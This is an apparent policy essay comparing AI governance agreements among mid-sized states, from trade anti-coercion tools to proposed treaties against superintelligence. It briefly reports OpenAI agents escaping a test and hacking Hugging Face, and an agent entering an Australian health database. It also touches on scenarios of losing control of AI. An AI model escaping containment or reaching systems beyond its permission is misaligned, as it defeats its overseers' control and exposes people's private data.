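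The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is the most developed law of this kind, and it is only partly automatic. The EU wrote it after a dispute between Lithuania and China. In 2021, Lithuania allowed Taiwan to open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese". China stopped clearing Lithuanian goods through customs and pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. Only about 1 per cent of Lithuania's exports went directly to China, so the pressure on companies was the greater threat. The EU complained to the WTO in 2022 but suspended the case two years later without a ruling.

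The instrument took effect in December 2023 and covers threats as well as actions, if a country uses trade or investment to make the EU or one of its members change a policy. It has four steps:

1. The Commission examines the case, normally for up to four months.
2. EU governments decide whether it amounts to coercion, usually within eight to ten weeks. This takes a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population.
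3. The Commission tries to settle the dispute by negotiation.
4. If that fails, the Commission can propose countermeasures, which governments also vote on. These can include tariffs and limits on services, investment, patents or access to public contracts.

No single government can veto the response, so a leading producer cannot block it by threatening or rewarding one member. The range of countermeasures also matters, because the United States sells far more digital services to Europe than it buys and has more to lose there than in a dispute about goods. But the first two steps can take six months, and Canada gave up its tax in two days.

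European governments discussed using the instrument against American tariffs in 2025 and against China's rare-earth controls that October, but did not start the procedure. On 17 January 2026, Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries that had sent troops to Greenland, which the United States wanted to acquire from Denmark. Macron called on the EU to use the instrument. The EU did not use it, but prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods. Trump dropped the threat on 21 January, after talks with the head of NATO. Share prices had also fallen sharply, so it is hard to say how much the European response contributed.

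Two of the eight countries, Norway and Britain, are outside the EU and would have had no claim to its protection. A coalition that included Norway, Canada and Japan would need either a similar arrangement of its own or a promise from the EU to treat an attack on any of them as an attack on an EU member.

### Reserves and the price of leaving

Brookings expects even a cautious group of mid-sized states to provoke Washington, which could attach conditions to exports of AI chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, or use defence relationships to discourage members. Brookings recommends that the group keep shared stocks of advanced chips and make sure members can move their work between cloud providers.

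A stock of chips could keep hospitals and power grids running through a dispute, but the coalition holding it would soon fall far behind in compute. If a coalition held all the AI compute outside the United States and China, about 18 per cent of the total, and received no new chips while compute elsewhere kept growing 3.3-fold a year, its share would fall to about 6 per cent after one year and 2 per cent after two.

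The coalition would also need models to run on those chips. Brookings suggests open-weight models as a fallback, but many of the best are Chinese, and Beijing has been weighing limits on foreign access to its leading models. The coalition would have to test the fallback models before a crisis. Otherwise, when its hospitals needed them, it would have to either forbid them under its own rule or suspend the rule.

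Japan's experience with rare earths gives some idea of how long it takes to reduce dependence. After China held back shipments during a dispute in 2010, Japan built up stocks and helped finance an Australian producer, Lynas. China's share of Japan's supply fell from about 90 per cent to about 60 over roughly a decade.

A coalition can also give its members more to lose by leaving. Brookings proposes that members get access to shared compute, models and public contracts only while they keep contributing. If these benefits were worth 3 to Canada in the nine-state example, it would get 8.5 by staying and 4 by leaving. To make Canada leave, the producer would then need to inflict a loss of more than 4.5 on Canada alone, three times as much as before.

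Withdrawing shared benefits from a member that leaves seems better than fining it, because the member would lose only what it no longer paid for. A fine would punish a government that had given in under pressure and might frighten others away from joining. A long notice period would also help, because the producer would have to bear the cost of its own tariffs for, say, two years before the member it was targeting was free of the rule. But governments accept such terms only if the shared benefits exist, and at present most of them don't.

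### Is the dependence already too great?

In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the foreign affairs columnist Gideon Rachman doubts that mid-sized states can escape their position. He argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. He wrote the column after the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen in November. They agreed on nothing significant, but he still found the meeting chilling.

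Much of the recent record supports this view. Canada abandoned a tax that its parliament had passed, two other governments settled the Nexperia dispute, and one American order cut off access to a model used worldwide. If mid-sized states build more of their economies on foreign AI, a similar order in 2030 will do more damage than the one in 2026 did.

Brookings largely accepts the diagnosis but proposes that mid-sized states limit the dependence by jointly focusing on AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids. Buyers in these sectors may care more about who controls a system than about its price, and Europe, Japan and South Korea already have strong companies in them. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, and committing even a small part of that in advance would give suppliers a reason to invest.

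The most useful part of Brookings's argument is probably its comparison of Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project. Airbus had money, binding orders and a company responsible for the product, while Gaia-X had a standards association and little capital, and never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. Brookings concludes that a group of mid-sized states needs funded projects with someone in charge of each, and that large spending decisions should require a supermajority so that no member can hold up the rest.

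Brookings admits that cost is a serious objection. The programme would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. Even if the money were found, much of the equipment would be American. Japan's main project, Noetra, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which remain subject to American export law.

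Rachman's objection applies more strongly to a coalition that seeks independence than to one that only wants developers to test their models. The second kind needs enough alternatives to survive a dispute for a year or two, and enough unity that no member faces one alone. Noetra does not expect its first large model until around 2028, and the EU's new computing centres should open in mid-2028. Governments could set up a compensation fund and agree on joint tariffs much sooner, because neither requires new chips.

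## Which AI agreements among mid-sized states are binding so far?

Between September 2024 and November 2026, mid-sized states signed or endorsed five notable AI agreements: one treaty, three declarations and one bilateral statement. None is legally binding on any government yet. The treaty, the Council of Europe's AI convention, has too few ratifications to take effect.

Some binding AI rules exist. The EU's AI Act binds developers, but a single legislature enacted it. Southeast Asia's new digital agreement will be binding, but its AI provisions only set up cooperation. The World AI Cooperation Organization is also based on a treaty, but China leads it.

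An agreement is most useful to a coalition if many of the right states have joined, it binds them, it reaches companies in states outside it, and those states lose something by staying out.

### A treaty that needs four more ratifications

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its AI convention opened for signature in September 2024. Parties must make sure that AI systems respect human rights and do not undermine elections or courts. They also need rules on who is accountable for harm and on transparency, including ways to identify AI-generated content.

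The official text (Council of Europe, 2024) leaves governments a lot of discretion. They must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, in a manner appropriate to their own legal systems. Article 16 comes closest to a coalition's testing rule. It obliges parties to require tests before an AI system's first use, but only "where appropriate", and it sets no threshold, pass mark or penalty. A government that rarely found a test appropriate could probably still say it complied.

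Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies working for them. For all other companies, each government can either apply the convention's principles and duties directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU declared that it would apply the duties to companies through the AI Act.

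The convention therefore gives a Californian developer that sells in Paris few, if any, new duties. Ratification may still make the developer's existing duties harder to abolish, because if the EU repealed the AI Act once the convention was in force, it would need another way to meet its treaty obligations.

The convention also has three exemptions:

- **National security.** Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) notes that this holds whoever carries out the activity, so it would cover a private developer working for an intelligence agency.
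- **National defence.** Defence is entirely outside the convention.
- **Research.** Systems that are not yet available for use are exempt, unless someone tests them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The research exemption does not clearly cover tests that put people's private data at risk. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, they could have reached such data, so a party could argue that the convention covers that kind of test. However, OpenAI runs its main laboratories in the United States, which is not a party.

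The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states (Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). It takes effect three to four months after meeting that requirement. On 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, but only the EU had ratified it, so it could not take effect before February 2027.

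The EU's ratification counts toward the five required, but not toward the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, so those three will probably have to come from the 15 other Council of Europe members that have signed. Together with the EU's, ratifications by Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and any other signatory, such as Canada, would be enough.

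The AI convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, but more than two years after it opened for signature, it had just one. The landmine treaty needed 40 and was in force fifteen months after it opened for signature. Governments have had little reason to hurry, because the AI convention does not restrict trade with non-parties.

The United States signed the convention under the Biden administration. The convention is the only one of the five instruments that a leading producer has signed, but the signature does not oblige the United States to carry out the convention's duties.

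### Military AI

The convention leaves out defence, which governments discuss at a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration with 20 principles. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that these include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing, and sharing information about how governments oversee such systems where this is "consistent with national security".

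The declaration is not binding, and support for the process has shrunk. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a more modest "blueprint for action" at the previous summit in Seoul. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even without a legal commitment. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and Europe, so the stricter text was probably not the only reason support fell.

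The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a prisoner's dilemma, because governments don't want to limit themselves while their adversaries go ahead. A declaration that neither the United States nor China endorsed does little to reduce that reluctance.

### The September call

Norway and Finland launched the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Two days later, Australia's prime minister, who had signed it, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

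The leaders made three demands, according to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation.
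3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The word "mandatory" has no legal effect here, because no signatory promised to pass a law requiring the tests. The third demand is only that governments "explore" an institution.

The 20 countries at launch were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also signed. The Norwegian government counts 22 leaders because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The call remains open to others. A day after the launch, Stanciuc counted 21 countries, with Britain,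 France, India and Japan among those that had not signed.

Support among the states that supply the chip industry is patchy:

| Supplier | September call, at launch | Paris Call, November | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Signed | Signed | Covered by the EU's ratification |
| Germany | Signed | Did not sign | Covered by the EU's ratification |
| Japan | Did not sign | Signed | Signed, not ratified |
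| South Korea | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Taiwan | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could do the most to halt chip production under an ordinary treaty, but only the Netherlands signed the September call. South Korea's absence matters most because the country makes high-bandwidth memory. Its president, Lee Jae Myung, described a different plan to the General Assembly, a "Global AI Hub" to ensure that every country gets AI's basic benefits.

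At a Security Council meeting that week, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. The two leading producers may therefore accept limited rules they negotiate with each other but reject broader ones from a coalition.

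### The Paris Call

Nine governments and nine developers signed the Paris Call of 9 November, according to the list on Government.nl. The governments are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The developers are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, names only six governments, omitting Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but adds a tenth company, Japan's Sakana AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

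The signatories promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository. They also agreed to work on alert systems for serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised a need for laws on who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They also committed to having mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training and internal use. This goes further than most market-access conditions.

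The promise of outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets a government institute test its models could reasonably claim it doesn't need to change anything.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacks effective means of enforcement. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits, meaning agreed levels of danger at which a developer must stop. If an evaluator finds that a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, the developer has promised to disclose the risk and to have a way of shutting the model down, but not to shut it down or delay its release.

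In September, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) had urged governments to restrict *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The Paris Call is less strict and only asks developers to monitor new abilities and manage the risks.

The criticism seems fair, but the Paris Call did get leading American developers to consent to rules about their laboratories, which a treaty among these nine governments could not do. That consent depends on the companies' goodwill and does not cover Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

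### Britain, Norway and the G20

Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway signed a statement of intent on AI. Their ministers agreed to explore cooperation on data centres, military AI, research and international rules. The British AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway, will share their practices for testing and evaluating models. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

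The statement could still be useful, because the two institutes don't need a treaty to start work on the common tests that mutual recognition requires.

Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly that he would make AI central to the presidency and seek a single set of global principles and standards. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) again reported that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20.

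The G20 is a difficult place to make a binding rule because its members normally decide by consensus, publish joint statements instead of treaties, and include both the United States and China. Another member is Argentina, whose president, Javier Milei, told the General Assembly that his country was committed to "not regulate preemptively". Britain could more realistically use the meetings to find governments that would sign something stronger elsewhere.

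Other meetings in 2027 could serve the same purpose. The UN holds its second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York on 3 and 4 May, and Switzerland hosts an AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June.

### The fear of being kept out

Many developing countries worry more about losing access to frontier models than about the models themselves. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects similar statements. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said his country refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia". India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

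Their worry is reasonable. A limit on training new frontier models would preserve the lead of a few companies in two countries. Even a testing rule could hold back latecomers, because a $5 million test that is a minor expense for OpenAI could ruin a start-up in Karachi.

A high threshold would largely solve the start-up's problem. If only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations needed the test, it would probably be years before any company in Pakistan or Nigeria had to take it. But a threshold would not help a Nigerian hospital that relies on an American model and has to wait while someone tests the next version, or that loses access to the model.

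The leaders behind the September call seem to have expected this objection. They said oversight should not widen the gap in countries' access to AI's benefits, and Kenya and South Africa signed. But the call offered no money, and a coalition that wants Nigeria or Pakistan to join may need a fund like the Montreal Protocol's. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has already backed a proposed UN fund to help countries build AI capacity. Its prime minister also linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt.

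Another objection is that a small coalition would draft the rules without most other states. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said AI must have rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". A small coalition can't meet that standard when it first drafts a treaty, but it can invite observers to the first negotiations, as Canada did for the landmine talks, and let later members vote on changes.

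### How the five instruments compare

| Instrument | Who joined | Does it bind? | Does it reach companies in outside states? | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, one ratification | Not yet | Only through parties' own laws | None |
| Military AI declaration | 35 states | No | No | None |
| September call | 20 countries and the Commission president, at launch | No | It only urges them to act | None |
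| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies | No | Yes, if they signed | Some reputation, at most |
| UK–Norway statement | Two governments | No | No | None |

### What would turn the September call into a treaty?

The people who signed the September call had enough authority to sign a treaty. Apart from von der Leyen, each was a head of state, a head of government or a foreign minister, and Article 7 of the Vienna Convention lets such people act for their states without special authorisation. They would need a different text, with at least six changes:

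1. **A duty on governments.** The call tells companies what to do. A treaty would have to say that each party *shall* forbid anyone to supply a frontier model on its territory until an independent evaluator has tested it.
2. **Definitions.** Negotiators would have to settle which models the rule covers, who may test them, how much access the testers get, and what happens to a model that fails.
3. **A deadline for reporting incidents.** "Serious" would need a definition, and governments would need to know whom to tell and within how many hours or days.
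4. **An institution.** Parties would have to create one, pay for it, and give it a voting rule and the power to update technical standards.
5. **Consequences.** The treaty would have to set a penalty for a party that does not enforce the rule, and decide how to treat companies from non-parties. Without these, it would bind its members but could be as cheap to refuse as the Council of Europe convention.
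6. **Final clauses.** These include the entry-into-force threshold, the terms of withdrawal and a procedure for disputes.

Each government would then have to ratify the treaty and pass a law to carry it out.

The ratification threshold needs care because eight of the 20 countries belong to the EU. EU law generally stops member states from making treaties on their own if those treaties could affect common EU rules such as the AI Act. The EU would probably have to ratify for them, as it did with the Council of Europe convention. The founding group of 20 countries and the Commission president would then provide only 13 ratifications, 12 from the other states and one from the EU, and could not meet a threshold of 15 on its own. If the EU's ratification counted as 27, as it does under the new electronic-commerce agreement, the same group would have 39.

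The signatories could also add a protocol to the Council of Europe convention, whose preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. Canada, Iceland, Moldova, Norway and the EU have already signed the convention, and it has a secretariat the signatories could use. But they would have to write new rules on research and security, since a protocol that kept the convention's exemptions would miss some of the most dangerous uses of frontier models.

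The leaders set no date for negotiations. After Canada invited other states to ban landmines, a treaty was signed in 14 months and became binding in 29. At that pace, a treaty based on the September call would be ready to sign in November 2027 and in force in February 2029. States could act sooner by agreeing to apply the treaty provisionally before it enters into force, as Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows. Norway could then start refusing untested models in late 2027, while other countries were still ratifying, if its parliament had passed the necessary law.

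## What would a coalition treaty on the most advanced AI contain, and would it work?

The September call asks developers to test their models before release. Under a much more radical proposal, mid-sized states would stop everyone, including the United States and China, from building *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens make this proposal in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a joint paper by the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture.

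### The race behind the proposal

The premise comes from their earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. Once AI does most of the work of AI research, whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest, so the leader pulls away. Suppose one country is three months ahead and its AI lets it do research twice as fast as its rival. Over the next year it makes 24 months of progress at the rival's pace while the rival makes 12, so its lead grows to 15 months. Eventually the leader has a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power to overcome every other state.

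According to the paper, a race between superpowers would end in one of three ways: one side wins, humans lose control of the AI and perhaps die out, or the losing side attacks before it is too late. Mid-sized states can't win such a race or stop it alone. They can ally with a superpower and hope, a strategy known in the paper as the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the ally must win, keep control of its AI and avoid a major war. If each had an even chance (odds invented for illustration), the wager would succeed one time in eight, and even then the smaller state would have no defence against its protector.

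The claim that the lead can only grow is the weak point of the argument. It assumes that rivals can't steal or copy the leader's methods, and that research won't run into limits that faster thinking can't remove, such as a shortage of chips. According to the paper, outcomes are much harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate research. A government could still worry that the lead will keep growing without being sure that it will.

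### What the treaty would do

Members would accept limits on their own AI work and inspections to check them. The proposal borrows these from other drafts, and mostly concerns how to get outsiders to accept them too:

- **Export controls.** Members would stop supplying non-members with hardware and software relevant to AI.
- **Import restrictions.** Members would restrict AI services from non-members.
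- **A ladder of penalties.** The treaty would define a series of breaches, each more dangerous than the last, and attach a penalty to each. The penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation.
- **Joint escalation.** All members would move up the ladder together. Outsiders would know in advance what each breach would cost them, and could not easily single out one member for retaliation.
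- **Self-defence.** In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack.

Negotiators might, for instance, agree on targeted sanctions for conducting a large training run without inspectors, and an embargo for using AI to design its successor.

The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for the trade restrictions. Both are weaker than they look, because the United States helped write them. The import restrictions would also be expensive from the first day. Because they depend on a service's country of origin, they are harder to defend at the WTO than a testing rule, and a Norwegian hospital could lose access to American models that had passed every test.

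### Could it enter into force without India?

The treaty would take effect once its members together had at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. The paper argues that a group this size can put real pressure on a superpower, and that waiting until then spares members the full consequences of confrontation while the group is still too small to matter.

The launch signatories of the September call are a natural starting point. The table uses rounded 2025 estimates, including a world economy of about $117 trillion at market exchange rates and a world population of 8.2 billion.

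| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Meets both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 launch signatories | 15% | 6% | No |
| The same, with the whole EU | 25% | 9% | No |
| Signatories, whole EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea | 34% | 12% | No |
| Signatories and India | 19% | 24% | No |
| Signatories, whole EU and India | 29% | 27% | Yes |
| Signatories, whole EU, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 29% | 21% | Yes |

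The second row is the more realistic base because the European Commission's president signed the call and the EU would probably have to ratify for its members. It passes the GDP test easily but falls about 870 million people short of the population test. India alone would close that gap. Without India, the coalition would need at least four more countries, because Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria, the three most populous countries apart from India and the two leading producers, have only about 780 million people combined.

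So it can be done without India, but not by the countries that have shown the most interest. Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil have all signed the treaty for China's AI organisation. Nigeria is wary of limits on AI. Pakistan is the most promising of the four, because Jahangir and Hendrix report that it backed calls to pace frontier AI despite worrying about gatekeeping. Türkiye, which is already in the group, wants more than the call asks for. President Erdoğan told the General Assembly that a common legal framework for AI was "long overdue" and urged a UN convention.

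A treaty would also have to specify how GDP is measured. The 20 signatories' share of world GDP falls from 15 per cent to about 12 or 13 per cent at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries.

A bigger problem is that neither test measures chip production. The last coalition in the table includes the Netherlands and Germany but not Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, so its export controls would leave AI developers with nearly all of their memory and processors. A third test, such as a minimum share of high-bandwidth memory production, would fix this but also give South Korea a veto.

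### Do governments think the danger is that serious?

A state that joined this treaty would risk its trade, its access to AI and possibly its alliances. Joining makes sense only if its leaders think superintelligence could destroy the country. Many researchers take that possibility seriously. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

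Leaders are worried too. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney about new rules for AI, Carney replied within ten minutes that Canada would take part. Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to set norms and constraints. Amadori reports that more than 70 British politicians from several parties have called for an international ban on superintelligent AI.

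The texts governments have signed are much milder. The September call, in the version published by the President of the Republic of Finland, warns that AI development could outpace the ability to manage its risks, but mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction. The Paris Declaration, published on Government.nl, describes AI systems as "unprecedented drivers of economic, scientific, and social progress". Governments that write like this want a lot of AI and want it to be safer. Nothing they have signed suggests they would accept an embargo to prevent AI from being built.

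### Would the penalties outweigh the prize?

When the proposal appeared online, one reader objected that if American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, they would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at decisive advantage. A co-author called the objection reasonable and said it was why the treaty includes the more extreme measures. He added that in darker scenarios, economic penalties could at least slow the superpowers while mid-sized states got more serious about military deterrence.

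The objection is stronger than the reply. In 2018, the economists Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare estimated that losing all foreign trade would cost the United States between 2 and 8 per cent of its GDP. The immediate disruption would be worse, but a coalition with a quarter of the world economy could cut off only part of that trade. *The Coalition*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 per cent of GDP a year at its peak. A government that believes it is racing for control of the future could bear the coalition's penalties.

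Convincing a government that the AI race is dangerous might do more than an embargo to stop it from racing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the government values winning at 100 and thinks it has a 40 per cent chance, so racing is worth 40. An embargo that imposes penalties of 30 reduces that to 10, and the government carries on. Now suppose it comes to believe that the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a disaster that it values at −500. Racing is then worth 40 − 50 = −10, even before any penalty.

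But a superpower that stops removes the danger only if its rival stops too. The proposal therefore relies on the coalition growing until either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining. China's accession would be powerful because it would also satisfy the population test without India. But it would look to Washington like a Chinese-led embargo, which might make the United States race harder.

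MIRI's essay goes further, arguing that deterrence is unlikely to work at all because some powerful actors will be so drawn by the promise of unlimited wealth and power that no threat will deter them. It concludes that cautious states would have to make it physically impossible to build superintelligence with unsafe methods.

### Could the coalition see a breach?

Satellites can find a large data centre and its power supply, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing. Size isn't a reliable clue either, because a frontier training run needs only a tiny share of the world's chips. The most dangerous work might be an experiment that a few researchers run without ever using a large cluster.

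Under joint escalation, each false alarm could start a round of sanctions. Suppose 5 of every 100 large data centres are doing forbidden work, and the coalition's intelligence catches 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. It would flag four or five data centres correctly and nine or ten wrongly, so about two alarms in three would be false. Inspections would settle most of these cases, but the United States and China, being outside the treaty, would have no duty to admit inspectors.

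### Would members stay in under American pressure?

The same online reader pointed out that the United States could pressure each member separately and make early defection attractive. The proposal's defenders agreed and said they had not had time to address this in the first version. They suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but relied mainly on the members' own conviction. They argued that a government would be hard to tempt away if it expected even the best outcome to leave its state powerless under an American-controlled superintelligence.

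Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, is much harsher, calling the plan "an outright impossible sell". He praises the paper for being honest about what it would take to influence American AI development from outside, but thinks those requirements show why it can't be done. The plan, he says, gives countries no way to back out, greatly rewards defection, and asks politically very different countries to take an all-or-nothing risk together.

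Mid-sized states also have an alternative that is less demanding at first. Forethought, a research group, advises them to help the United States beat China and to use Washington's need for their help as leverage. This is close to the Vassal's Wager, but with negotiated terms. Chatham House warns that a junior partner in such an arrangement has few options if its patron's priorities change. Still, Washington could make Japan or the Netherlands an attractive offer of this kind on the day the treaty opened for signature.

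The reply is probably right that the treaty depends on governments' conviction. But a treaty can't create that conviction, and heavy exit penalties could deter governments that lack it from joining.

### Is dangerous research an armed attack?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also use force just before an attack. They usually cite a standard from an American letter of 1841, under which the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

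Training an AI model doesn't fit either test. The developer has attacked nobody and may not intend to, and a project that takes months leaves time for deliberation. In the closest precedent, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and said it was preventing a future nuclear attack. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter.

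The coalition could not solve this by writing a new definition of armed attack into its treaty. Under Article 103, the UN Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty, and a non-party would not have agreed to the definition. The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace, but the United States and China can each veto the authorisation.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a related argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expect great powers to stop a rival's superintelligence project with cyberattacks or strikes on its data centres. They are predicting what frightened states would do, and they could be right even if the strikes were illegal.

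The self-defence claim would probably do this coalition more harm than good. A strike on a data centre in Texas would itself be an armed attack, which would give the United States the right to defend itself. Norway, Canada and Germany have also promised, as NATO members, to treat an attack on American territory as an attack on themselves. The export controls don't need the self-defence clause, because a state may generally refuse to sell something as long as it respects its trade agreements.

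### Starting with Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft of November 2025, has the same goal but begins with the two leading producers. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would run the agreement and could later admit states with particular leverage over AI.

The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the Californian threshold for frontier models. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because these would let smaller runs produce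 stronger models. People could keep using existing AI.

MIRI argues in a separate article that the agreement could work even if some countries did not join. Members would control the supply of advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Countries outside the agreement could not secretly rent members' chips, and their own chips would wear out or become obsolete. Members would also forbid their citizens to help with banned research anywhere. If an outside country still came close to superintelligence, members would move from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling its hardware.

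This argument is of little use to a coalition of mid-sized states. MIRI assumes that the United States and China have joined the treaty, and says that an outsider would then find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. About 82 per cent of AI compute is in those two countries, so if they stay out, most of the chips are outside the treaty.

MIRI's draft acknowledges that the political will for it does not exist. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did announce that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. But that protects both countries' lead, while the draft would require them to stop extending it.

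### Chips only for countries with certified rules

Belfield (2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each country would regulate frontier AI at home, and an international agency would certify its regulatory system. Countries without certification could not import advanced chips.

The agreement would grow in stages. First, each advanced chip would get a unique identity in a registry. Random audits and records of every transfer would come next, followed by security features in the chips themselves. After that, eligibility to buy would depend on the agency's certificate. Belfield argues that chips suit this kind of control better than nuclear technology does. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, while the nuclear goods that governments jointly control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

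The agreement builds on American export controls, so it needs American cooperation. If the United States had no certified system of its own, Taiwan would have to stop sending it Nvidia's processors, which Taiwan is very unlikely to do. The design is better suited to preventing leakage, because it could stop a developer from escaping the rules by moving to a country with plenty of electricity and no regulator. Belfield also assumes progress will keep depending heavily on compute, and says the case would be much weaker if better algorithms made large clusters less important. Kaplan's account of how Anthropic trained its 2026 models suggests this is already happening to some extent.

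### One test, accepted by every member

A modest treaty would require an independent test before anyone sold a frontier model in a member country, but would not restrict development. Members would recognise one another's test certificates, and those of equally good American and Chinese testing laboratories.

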